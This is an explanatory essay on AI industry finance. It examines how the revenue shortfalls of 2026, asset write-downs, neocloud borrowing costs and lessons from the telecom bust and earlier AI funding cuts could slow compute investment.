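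Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even when the average forecast stays the same. If the two possible values change to 220 and 20, buying now still brings 20, while waiting brings 60. A surprising quarter can therefore delay orders just by making buyers less sure of their forecasts. Good news can't increase investment as quickly, because a company can stop placing orders much faster than chip factories and power companies can expand supply. *GATE* represents this limit on expansion with adjustment costs.

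The case for waiting is weaker in AI than in many industries, because waiting can also reduce sales. In the first example, the company should buy at once if a year's delay would lose it more than 20 in sales. An AI developer could easily lose that much if rivals trained better models in the meantime.

Reselling compute was also easy in the summer of 2026. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the usual price of a year's compute at $10–15 million per megawatt in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. SpaceX, which had built data centres without first lining up a customer, could charge Anthropic and Google $25–40 million for the same amount. He estimated that SpaceX would recover its entire outlay in a year at that price.

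Those prices came from a market in which the leading developers all wanted more compute. A single developer that had bought too much could have sublet the excess, perhaps at a profit, so its purchase was close to reversible. If revenue disappointed across the industry, many companies would be trying to get rid of compute at the same time and few would want it, so purchases would be much harder to reverse.

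### Why revenue falls short

Revenue can disappoint because a new model is less capable than customers or investors expected, because competition lowers prices, because customers adopt AI slowly, or because developers hold back their best models. Of these causes, only weak capability means that AI itself is progressing slowly. Advanced AI would then arrive later even if nobody cut a budget, and a cut would delay it further.

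Price competition can make a highly capable technology a poor investment. If developers halve their prices and customers use 60% more AI, revenue falls by 20%. Dylan Patel described how easily a newcomer could rent chips, download an open-weight model and sell access for more than the chips cost. He also thought customers were keeping most of the value AI created. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, was making far more from using Anthropic's models than Anthropic was making in profit from selling them. AI could therefore change the economy a great deal while its developers struggled to raise money.

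Amodei worried most about slow adoption when he ordered compute. He thought AI could amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one or two years, but he was much less certain when it would earn trillions of dollars. Ma reported that he thought it might take another year or two, and possibly as many as five. New drugs, for instance, still have to go through research, regulation and manufacturing. Even a company that forecast the technology perfectly could run out of money before customers adopted it.

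Revenue can also stall when companies hold back their most capable models for safety or regulatory reasons. In August 2026, Dylan Patel said that OpenAI was withholding a model called Astra and that Anthropic was withholding what many people took to be the next version of its Mythos model. He said the best model in the world had finished training in February. Meanwhile, competitors were catching up with the models that customers could buy, which limited what the two companies could earn from each megawatt of compute.

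He also described the possibility that Anthropic's revenue was growing more slowly because the company had raised its training effort. Anthropic was adding compute every month, but its annualized revenue was no longer rising by $25 billion a month, so he inferred that more of the new compute was going to research and less to customers. If he was right, a forecaster who took the slowdown as a sign of smaller training budgets would have it backwards. The inference is indirect, however, because falling prices or weaker demand could have produced the same figures.

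A revenue shortfall reduces operating cash by the same amount whatever its cause, but the cause can affect how much new equity and debt a company can raise. Investors may be patient if a finished model is waiting for approval, because they can expect revenue once it goes on sale. They have less reason to be patient during a price war, which could keep profits low for years. A price war might therefore lead to deeper budget cuts than a delayed release, although neither would show that AI had stopped improving.

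### OpenAI's shortfall in autumn 2026

OpenAI missed its revenue target by about as much as Amodei's imaginary company. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. That figure was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a target of around $62 billion. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Insiders said that customers had since stopped increasing their spending.

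OpenAI's trouble seems to come from a weak product in a competitive market. The *Journal* report at least partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester was impressed by its ability to operate a computer but advised programmers to use Anthropic's Opus 5.5 instead. Meanwhile, Google's new Neon model was gaining market share. Customers had better options, so OpenAI's trouble is poor evidence that AI in general had stopped improving.

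Two flat months are weak evidence of a trend, especially when companies choose how to calculate annualized revenue. Forlini notes that they can base it on a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly and told her that annualized revenue from its business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

OpenAI was already having difficulty raising money. *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) reported at the end of October that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round by a third, from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its asking valuation by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It was now trying to sell about 1.6% of the company at the lower valuation, after hoping to sell about 2.1% at the higher one. By early December it had secured only about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors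 Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

The budget limit would predict this after a revenue miss, but the timing makes the cause uncertain. OpenAI lowered its fundraising target about five weeks before the press reported that its revenue had stalled. Investors in the round may have known about the stall earlier, but they also had other complaints. In *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, Landymore (2026) reported that they were frustrated by the company's opaque finances and how quickly it was spending cash. In September OpenAI had also told them that its annualized revenue would be about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before. Axios reported in October that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full. The correction changed investors' view of OpenAI but did not affect how much customers paid.

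Reserves can absorb a shortfall of this size. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, so the $10 billion it cut from its target would have lasted less than three months. Forlini's source said OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at the same rate if it could spend all of it.

### Anthropic's growth and share sale

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026 and $47 billion in late May, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, more than seven times the level at the end of 2025. Anthropic had therefore already exceeded the fivefold yearly growth that Amodei used as his example of a ruinous disappointment.

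Tully reported that the number of business customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Its revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents in the fourth quarter of 2025 to just over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026.

Quarterly growth slowed from about 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But a company that had ordered compute for 150% growth would have had far too much, for the reason the accelerator example illustrates.

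Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, but its public offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, below the $1.8–2.0 trillion investors had expected. By 4 December, the shares were trading 45% above the offering price.

The company received about $91.6 billion from the offering, which is the relevant figure for its budget. News reports of how much the offering raised range from $81 billion to more than $100 billion. Existing shareholders could also sell shares in the offering, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), none of the money from those sales would go to the company. Later rises in the share price don't add to the company's cash, although they let it raise more from each new share it sells.

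### Did the money leave AI or change hands?

Anthropic received nearly $118 billion, including money from a private share sale. That was almost twelve times the amount OpenAI had cut from its target. Ma reported that in the week OpenAI made the cut, SpaceX borrowed $40 billion and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares. Not all of that money was for AI, and Meta had not yet raised its $95 billion, but the amounts are large enough to suggest that investors were not abandoning the industry.

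Some of OpenAI's potential funding probably went to Anthropic. Landymore reports that an investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Share prices on 4 December, the day of the report on OpenAI's revenue, fit this view. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power built for AI, fell 12%, while Anthropic's barely moved. Investors apparently saw OpenAI's weakness as bad for companies that supply AI developers but not for its main rival.

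Raising money was nonetheless becoming harder across much of the industry. The shares and bonds of neoclouds had fallen in October on worries about debt, and the rating agency S&P Global had lowered its outlook for Meta to negative. Landymore also mentions fears of stricter regulation after the Democrats' victory in the November elections. Such fears can reduce a developer's funding before any new law affects its sales.

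Whether investors take money out of the AI industry or move it between developers matters a great deal for arrival dates, because many forecasts depend on how much compute the leading developer uses. If investors move $10 billion from a struggling developer to a more successful one, the largest training run may stay the same size or even grow. If they put that money into government bonds instead, at least one developer will have to cut its training budget unless reserves cover the loss.

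### Did anyone cut a training budget?

OpenAI expected to use more cash in 2026 than it had planned. This is evidence against a large cut to research, which would normally reduce cash use. It doesn't rule one out, because weak revenue also increases cash use. OpenAI is private and doesn't publish its full accounts, so outsiders could easily miss a modest cut.

In August, before the shortfall, Dylan Patel thought the leading developers had been devoting a growing share of their compute to research for about three months. He estimated that they used about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for training the models they release and 40% for serving customers. OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks that summer, but he cited this as an example of safety concerns and regulation slowing the company, not as a sign that it was short of money.

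His estimate also suggests that a revenue miss could at first increase training. If customers use a quarter less AI than a developer planned for, a tenth of its total compute becomes available. The developer has already paid for that compute and could use it for research and training, raising their combined share from 60% to 70%. The lost revenue would affect the developer later, when it decided how much compute to order for the following years.

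Weak revenue would be more likely to make OpenAI cut its training budget from 2027 onward than in the autumn of 2026. It plans to go public in 2027, and the amount it can raise will depend on how fast investors then expect its revenue to grow.

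## How write-downs and tight credit deepen the cuts

Weak revenue also lowers the value of equipment that companies have already bought. When a company can no longer expect a data centre to earn back the value recorded in its accounts, it has to lower that value and report the difference as a loss, called a write-down or impairment. The write-down itself uses no cash, but lenders and shareholders may then provide less money for the next data centre.

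### From a paper loss to a smaller budget

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in cash and a data centre valued at $10 billion in its accounts. It owes lenders $8 billion, which leaves shareholders with $4 billion of equity. The company had expected the data centre to bring in $13 billion, after running costs, over its remaining life. Rents for computing then fall, and the company expects only $9 billion.

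Under US accounting rules, the company first compares the asset's recorded value with all the cash it still expects from the asset. Because the expected $9 billion is less than the recorded $10 billion, the company must cut the recorded value to what a buyer would pay. That will be less than $9 billion, since the money arrives over several years. If the price is $8 billion, the company books a $2 billion loss, which reduces its equity from $4 billion to $2 billion but leaves its $2 billion in cash unchanged.

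Loan conditions can force the company to repay debt because of a paper loss. Suppose the lenders require debt to stay at or below three times equity. The write-down raises the ratio of debt to equity from two to four. To get back to three, the company has to repay $2 billion, which is all the cash it had for new chips. Lenders might waive the condition in return for a fee or a higher interest rate. Many loan agreements instead compare debt with earnings before depreciation and write-downs, so the loss would not directly affect that ratio.

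The data centre is also worth less as collateral. A lender that advances 70% of its value would have lent $7 billion before but will lend only $5.6 billion now, so when a $7 billion loan comes up for renewal, the company must find $1.4 billion elsewhere. Lenders care about what they could sell the equipment for, so they may lend less even before the company records a write-down.

Credit ratings depend more on debt and cash flow than on recorded asset values. But a write-down can alert a rating agency that future income will be lower, and a lower rating makes new debt more expensive.

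Selling shares also becomes less attractive when their price falls. A company with a billion shares priced at $10 can raise $1 billion by selling 100 million new ones, which gives the buyers 9% of the company. At $5 a share, it has to sell 200 million and give up 17%. Existing shareholders might prefer a smaller data centre to giving up that much of the company.

Most of these effects come from the news that income will be lower, which investors often hear before accountants record the write-down. A forecaster who has already reduced a company's funding because of weak expected revenue would double-count much of the damage by also subtracting the write-down. The write-down does further damage mainly through loan conditions based on recorded values, and by surprising investors if they had trusted the old figures.

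### How long does an AI chip stay useful?

The size of a write-down depends on how quickly the company has already been reducing the equipment's recorded value. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected useful life, and each year's share is that year's depreciation. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), an analysis for Goldman Sachs, uses the example of a $50,000 chip with a five-year life, which depreciates by $10,000 a year. The table shows what happens if a better chip comes out after three years and the old one is then worth only $8,000.

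| Assumed life | Depreciation per year | Recorded value after three years | Write-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $16,667 | $0 | None |
| 4 years | $12,500 | $12,500 | $4,500 |
| 5 years | $10,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 6 years | $8,333 | $25,000 | $17,000 |

An owner who assumes that chips and servers will have a long useful life reports higher profits at first but risks a larger loss later. Lee and Greenbaum put the usual estimate at four to six years. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, published in late 2025, the economist Storm argued that the equipment could be economically obsolete within two or three years. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year, and Storm noted that its Blackwell chips needed new servers and far more power and cooling than their predecessors.

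The best evidence against such short lives is the rent customers pay for old chips. In spring 2026, Nvidia's A100 and H100 were well behind the leading edge but still rented for enough to suggest useful lives of five or six years or more. Old chips can still do less demanding work, such as answering routine queries or generating training data. But Lee and Greenbaum caution that the rents may reflect a shortage of compute. If so, they are a poor guide to what old chips would earn after an industry-wide revenue shortfall, when there would be compute to spare.

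Data centre buildings carry a similar risk. Companies usually depreciate them over about 20 years, but some designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

A chip keeps working after its owner writes down its value. If the owner fails, a hyperscaler or a developer with cash can buy or rent the chip for less than before, so part of the lenders' loss becomes a saving for whoever trains the next model. The harm to AI progress comes from companies ordering fewer new chips.

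### Falling prices and shrinking loans

Economists have studied how a fall in asset values can feed on itself through borrowing. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist set out one mechanism, the financial accelerator, in *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework* (1999). Lenders can't easily check how a borrower's project is going, so they charge more when the borrower has less of its own money at stake:

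cost of borrowing = safe interest rate + a premium that rises as equity ÷ assets falls

In the example above, the write-down lowered equity from a third of the company's assets to a fifth, so its next loan will cost more and it will buy less equipment. If many companies do the same, equipment prices fall, the companies' equity shrinks again and the premium rises further. In the three economists' simulations of an ordinary economy, the accelerator made investment respond nearly twice as strongly to an unexpected change in interest rates, but no one has shown that the same multiple applies to data centres.

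Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore's *Credit Cycles* (1997) concerns how much companies can borrow, rather than the interest they pay. In their model, borrowers use land both to produce goods and as collateral, and can borrow only as much as the land will be worth. AI companies could use chips in the same two ways. Suppose a company has $100 million of chips and $80 million of debt, and its lenders allow debt of up to 80% of the chips' value. If chip prices fall 5%, the company has $95 million of chips and $15 million of equity. At the 80% limit, that equity supports only $75 million of chips, so the company must sell $20 million worth, about a fifth of what it owns. If such sales push prices down another 2%, it must sell $6 million more.

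The cycle would probably be gentler for AI companies than in this example, because those that borrow for a fixed term don't usually have to sell chips whenever prices dip. Lower prices affect them when they next want a loan. In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, land also passes to people who use it less productively, which lowers output, but a struggling AI company's chips could go to a developer that makes better use of them.

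### How one customer's trouble spreads

Neoclouds are the companies most exposed to this kind of cycle. Their main business is renting out computing power for AI, which they often borrow money to build. Suppose a developer agrees to pay a neocloud $10 billion a year. The neocloud spends $3 billion on running costs and $6 billion on debt payments, which leaves $1 billion. If the developer runs low on money and negotiates the payment down to $8 billion, the neocloud is $1 billion short.

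The neocloud's lenders then have to accept late payment or take over the chips, and they will be warier of lending to other neoclouds, including healthy ones. The neocloud also cancels its own orders, so chip makers and builders lose sales. This doesn't have to happen if another developer wants the compute, as several did in the summer of 2026. One developer's financial trouble therefore spreads furthest when the whole industry has overestimated demand.

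A chip maker that has invested in its customers can lose both sales and the value of its investments if those customers struggle. Storm described how closely AI companies and their suppliers were tied together by late 2025. Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and owned about 5% of the neocloud CoreWeave. OpenAI rented computing from CoreWeave, in which it held shares, and from Oracle, which bought Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave's largest customer was Microsoft, another investor in OpenAI. Nvidia's rival AMD had given OpenAI the right to buy 10% of AMD for a penny a share.

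When AI is doing well, a chip maker's investments in its customers help them buy more chips. If AI disappoints, the chip maker's sales fall and its stakes lose value, so it has less to invest just when its customers most need money. But Nvidia could afford to help for some time. Its data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026 was $89.0 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Software Strategies Blog.

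Long contracts protect suppliers only as far as customers can pay. Software Strategies Blog reports that Oracle had $664 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and that Citi put the hyperscalers' combined backlog at about $1.7 trillion. One customer can account for much of such a backlog, as Anthropic's commitments of at least $475 billion show. Investors seem to recognise this risk, since they sold CoreWeave shares on news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

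Construction delays can start the same chain of events. A company waiting for a grid connection pays interest before it earns any rent. Lee and Greenbaum think delays alone mostly postpone spending. But if enough projects stall at once, investors may begin to doubt that customers will ever pay for the projects, and then cut their planned spending.

### Gartner's $8.5 trillion estimate

In October 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) calculated that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital expenditure, financing costs and a 12% return, but it forecast at most $3.6 trillion. If companies kept investing at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of spending could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030. Gartner did not expect owners to reach the 12% return before the end of 2032, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend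 risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026).

These figures depend heavily on how much of customers' spending reaches the equipment's owners. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reported that Gartner expected total AI revenue to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, with at most 30% of it counting towards the investment in data centres. That 30% would be only $1.3 trillion, so the $3.6 trillion forecast must be based on a larger total. The numbers would fit if $4.4 trillion were the revenue for 2030 alone and revenue over the whole period were about $12 trillion. Owners would then need about 70% of that revenue to reach $8.5 trillion.

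The 2030 cutoff also makes the gap look larger. Gartner expects capital expenditure of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, and its target appears to charge all of that against revenue earned by 2030, even though equipment bought in 2030 will keep producing revenue for years. Suppose spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, and all the equipment lasts five years. By the end of 2030, depreciation would total about $3.6 trillion, and a 12% return on the remaining value would add about $1.4 trillion. That would make the target about $5 trillion and reduce the shortfall from $4.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

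Earning less than a 12% return doesn't always require a write-down, either. Under the US test, a data centre that earns back its cost plus 3% a year is a poor investment but keeps its recorded value. In the five-year example, the equipment would still be recorded at $3.9 trillion at the end of 2030, so Gartner's $3.5 trillion is close to the value of everything at risk and is not a forecast of losses. The condition that spending continues at its current pace also matters, because companies that saw losses coming would probably cut investment first. The write-downs would then be smaller, but the cut would come sooner.

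Gartner's forecast for rented AI computing looks low. Gartner expects spending to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. At a steady growth rate, that adds up to about $460 billion over the four years, and Anthropic alone has ordered more than that. But Gartner may define the market narrowly, or Anthropic's contracts may run well past 2030.

The consultancy Bain reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It estimated that infrastructure spending could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, and that customers would need to spend more than $6 trillion a year on AI services to pay for it (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*).

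People who expect faster revenue growth can point to the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose combined annualised revenue was about $117 billion in autumn 2026. If that doubled every year, their revenue from 2027 to 2030 would total $3.5 trillion, close to Gartner's forecast for data centre owners. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the total would be $8.5 trillion. But developers spend only part of their revenue on compute. If they spent half, roughly what Anthropic does, their revenue would have to grow slightly more than threefold a year to supply $8.5 trillion.

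Revenue at frontier companies has recently grown faster than the required rate of about 3.2-fold a year. But four years of growth at that rate would bring the two companies' revenue to nearly $12 trillion in 2030, about 8% of world output. AI that earned so much would probably be close to transformative. Investors who count on such growth to repay Gartner's full $8.5 trillion are therefore betting that transformative AI will arrive early. If it takes longer, funding could run short before it arrives.

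Other businesses contribute too. Meta uses AI to sell more advertising, and the extra income may not be reported as AI revenue. Gartner's analysts have sounded more hopeful at other times. John Lovelock, who co-wrote the October research, had earlier told CFO Dive that there was no problem with the revenue that would flow into AI, although he expected some companies to fail. In May, Gartner (2026) predicted that businesses would start spending much more freely on AI during the year.

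Barclays was less hopeful by October. Its analysts estimated that businesses were spending only 5% of their technology budgets on AI, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*. They attributed strong server sales more to high memory chip prices than to businesses adopting AI.

### Neoclouds pay more to borrow

These doubts had begun to hurt neoclouds before any large write-down. The South Korean neocloud Elice priced its public offering on 6 October 2026, and investors asked for almost 400 times the number of shares on sale. AI shares fell around the world the next day, and Elice's shares dropped more than 32% when they began trading. The Australian company Firmus started marketing an offering on 7 October and shelved it within three days, according to *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026).

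CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% on 14 October. Its bonds yielded 9.675% when it issued them in June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By 20 October they yielded nearly 16%. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. Investors were paying about $79 for every $100 CoreWeave had promised to repay. Insurance against a default cost about $12 a year for every $100 of debt, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), citing Reuters.

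CoreWeave would have to pay roughly the higher yield on new bonds, though not on those it has already sold. Borrowing $10 billion without collateral would have cost about $970 million a year at June's rate and would cost $1.6 billion at 16%, so a data centre built with that money would have to earn over $600 million more each year to be worth building.

Prices for CoreWeave's other loans suggest that lenders worried more about the company than about the value of its equipment. Two of its term loans still traded at about 98 and 99 cents on the dollar, as did a secured loan with an investment-grade rating. If a borrower fails, secured lenders have first claim on the collateral, while holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds would get only what was left. If investors had expected the chips and customer contracts to become nearly worthless, the secured loan should have fallen much further.

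It is hard to say how much of the damage came from disappointment with AI. Barclays' and Gartner's warnings came out on the day of CoreWeave's worst fall, but so did a report of high inflation, which briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). Rising interest rates hurt indebted companies of every kind, but CoreWeave's bonds yielded far more than the 8.41% average for risky corporate bonds reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). In November investors also worried about new political obstacles to data centres, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026).

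Demand still seemed strong. Sirois (2026) reported in *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* that CoreWeave and its rival Nebius both said in November that they could not supply all the compute customers wanted. Companies that need to raise money have an incentive to claim strong demand, but the summer's high rents support the claim. Goldman Sachs also thought investors were overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimating what its equipment would earn.

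In a credit squeeze, lenders charge more, lend less or refuse to renew loans. In October lenders charged neoclouds more, and some companies also lost the chance to sell shares. Lenders had not withdrawn altogether. "There is still a price," a credit strategist at the bank SMBC told Reuters. Burns notes that CoreWeave had raised $4.2 billion in September by selling convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, at an interest rate of only 2.875%. But that was before the October fall, so it doesn't prove that CoreWeave could do it again.

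### Hyperscalers keep raising their spending

Hyperscalers were spending cash quickly, even with other businesses to support them. Of the four largest, only Microsoft brought in more cash than it spent in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Amazon burns cash, Intel flags weak PC demand* (2026).

On 30 October the rating agency S&P Global changed its outlook on Meta's debt from stable to negative. S&P forecasts that Meta will spend more than it brings in for at least three years (Estrada 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*).

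| S&P's forecast for Meta | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $140 billion | More than $225 billion | $252 billion |
| Free operating cash flow | −$22 billion | −$71 billion | −$39 billion |

S&P expects Meta's leverage, the ratio of debt to yearly earnings, to rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to more than 1.0 as early as 2027, which would be above the limit for its current rating. Most of the increase comes from leases, because S&P treats the rent Meta has promised to pay on long leases, such as those for data centres, much like debt. S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways to earn money from AI than its rivals, which rent computing to AI developers and other businesses. Meta disagrees and says AI is already increasing engagement and improving returns for businesses.

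A negative outlook means S&P might lower the rating within two years. Meta kept its AA- rating, and one step down would still leave it comfortably among the safer borrowers, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). The three years of negative cash flow total $132 billion, and the $95 billion of shares Meta plans to sell would cover more than two-thirds of that.

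None of the four largest hyperscalers lowered its spending plan after the autumn's bad news. Meta raised the bottom of its range for 2026 to $135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Revises Meta Outlook to Negative Amid Spending and Cash-Flow Uncertainty* (2026). Microsoft said its spending would accelerate, and Alphabet still planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. The squeeze had raised costs for the industry's weaker borrowers, but it may take longer to affect the hyperscalers because they had already ordered much of the equipment and could still borrow.

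Gartner expects the pressure to remain uneven. It predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, while hyperscalers could keep investing for years. If hyperscalers bought the failed companies' chips, developers would lose some suppliers but little of the existing compute. The market strategist Ed Yardeni argues that limits on money, power and political support could make the boom last longer. Growth could still slow without a crash. S&P expects Meta's capital expenditure to rise by at least 60% in 2027 and at most 12% in 2028, then level off.

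## How far and how long funding fell in earlier busts

By November 2026 none of the four largest hyperscalers had cut its spending plans, so there is no data yet from the current boom on how deep a cut might be. American telecoms companies spent heavily on internet networks in the late 1990s and then halved their investment, and funding for AI research was cut in the 1970s and again around 1990. These earlier busts help to estimate how far spending falls, how long it stays down and how much technical progress slows.

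### Telecoms investment after 2000

A 1996 law opened US telephone markets to more competition just as the internet was becoming popular. New companies rushed to lay optical fibre, glass strands that carry data as light. Doms (2004), in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, counts four nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. The chief executive of Level 3, a large fibre company, said that internet traffic would double every three to four months, or grow 8- to 16-fold a year, but it was roughly doubling each year.

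Annual investment by US telephone, mobile and cable companies fell 52%, from $118.1 billion in 2000 to $57.0 billion in 2003, according to *U.S. Broadband Investment Rebounded in 2017* (Brogan, 2018). Nearly two-thirds of the fall came in 2002. Even at its lowest, investment was slightly above its 1996 level, from which the boom had started. It has never returned to its 2000 peak. USTelecom's *Broadband Infrastructure* puts it at $92.6 billion in 2025, 22% below the peak before adjusting for inflation.

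Investment fell much more in some parts of the telecom industry than in others. Investment in wired telephone and fibre networks fell by 68%, from $79 billion in 2000 to $25 billion in 2004, and was still $28 billion in 2014 (Brogan 2015, *Broadband Investment Gains Continued in 2014*). Mobile and cable investment fell by about a quarter and had nearly recovered by 2005. New entrants to local telephone service, many of which did not survive, cut their spending by nearly 80% in two years.

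Many of these companies could not repay what they had borrowed. Global Crossing, which had built fibre networks around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Michael Powell, chairman of the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, said that year that telecoms companies owed nearly $1 trillion by some estimates.

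Internet use kept growing while investment halved between 2000 and 2003. US traffic rose ninefold over those three years, from 33 petabytes a month to 300, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Trends in Communications Equipment Prices* (2015). Even so, customers didn't buy enough of the technology, at high enough prices, to repay the people who had built it. McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* attributes the unsustainable investment surge of 2000 to overly optimistic expectations of profit.

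### What happened to the unused fibre

In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. Such figures exaggerate the waste because carriers lay spare strands for future growth and, as Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* points out, the fibre is only a small part of the whole system.

Spare capacity can help later users because bankruptcy lets a new owner buy it for less than it cost to build. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a network, goes bankrupt, and sells it for $2 billion. The original owner needed a profit of $1 billion a year to earn 10% on its investment. The new owner needs only $200 million, so it can charge customers much less.

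Fibre also becomes more useful after installation, because much of its capacity depends on the equipment at each end. In 1996 the best equipment sent eight channels of light down a single fibre. By 2004 it could send 160 faster channels, which together carried 80 times as much data.

It is less clear how much of the surplus anyone used. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2023) gave his impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any data. Better fibre had come on the market, and companies sometimes threaded it through empty conduits left over from the boom. In a reply under the same title, Magorian (2023) wrote that most of the old long-distance fibre should still be usable. Both could be right, since a company may prefer new fibre to old fibre that still works.

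Chips would probably stay useful for less time. An owner can't upgrade an old chip by changing the equipment around it, and a three-year slump would use up half to three-quarters of its four-to-six-year useful life. Early in a slump, unused chips would be cheap and fairly modern, so they could still help researchers and small companies. Data centre buildings and grid connections are more like the empty conduits, because they can serve later generations of chips if they have enough power and cooling.

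### How much technical progress slowed

Doms estimates that the capacity of the best fibre systems grew by about 115% a year from 1996 to 2000 and by close to 60% a year afterwards. Tenfold growth takes three years at the faster rate and almost five at the slower one, a delay of about two years.

The bust may not have caused all of that delay. Sending many channels down one fibre was a new technique in 1996, and the early improvements may have been the easiest. The speed of Intel's processors grew by 1.9% a month before 1997, 4.6% during the boom and 2.5% after 2000, so growth after 2000 was slow only compared with the unusually fast boom years.

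Companies also cut research less than construction. Doms estimates that US listed companies cut research and development by perhaps 4% in 2002 and a little more in 2003. A telecoms equipment maker could keep its engineers working while its customers stopped laying cable. An AI developer would find it harder to cut construction without cutting research, because its researchers need large amounts of the equipment it would stop buying.

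Falling prices also offset much of the cut in spending. US businesses spent 23% less on computers in 2001, but computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 21%, so businesses bought only 3.5% less computing than the year before. If AI hardware became cheaper at that rate, a developer could halve its budget over three years and buy as much compute in the last year as in the first. Forecasts that assume rapid growth in training compute would still be badly wrong, because the developer's yearly compute purchases would not have grown.

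### Which companies depend on investors for research

Research spending fell only slightly overall, but the change differed between companies. Companies fund research largely from cash flow and share sales, both of which vary a lot from year to year. In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) tested whether more cash flow or new equity led US high-tech companies to do more research during the 1990s research boom. Their dynamic models allowed a company's research spending to depend on its past spending as well as its current finances.

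Changes in the supply of finance affected research spending at young companies but not at mature ones. The effect on young companies was large enough to explain most of the 1990s boom in research.

A study like this has to separate the effect of money from the effect of opportunity. When a company has a promising idea, it wants to do more research and investors want to buy its shares, so research spending and share sales rise together even if neither causes the other. The result for mature companies is some evidence against this explanation, since the technology boom should have given them promising ideas too, but young companies may have had better ones. Hall (1992) and Himmelberg and Petersen (1994) also linked research spending to companies' own cash, but several later studies found only weak evidence that finance matters.

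OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the young companies in the study, while Alphabet and Meta resemble the mature ones. If the relationship also holds when funding shrinks, a fall in share prices would threaten research budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic more than at Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic is less typical of young companies, because few have had a reserve as large as the one from its recent share sale.

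### The AI funding cuts of the 1970s

AI research in the 1970s depended mostly on public money. Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field and published his report in 1973. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to combine them into a general science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of robotics. Many histories blame his report for a collapse in British funding.

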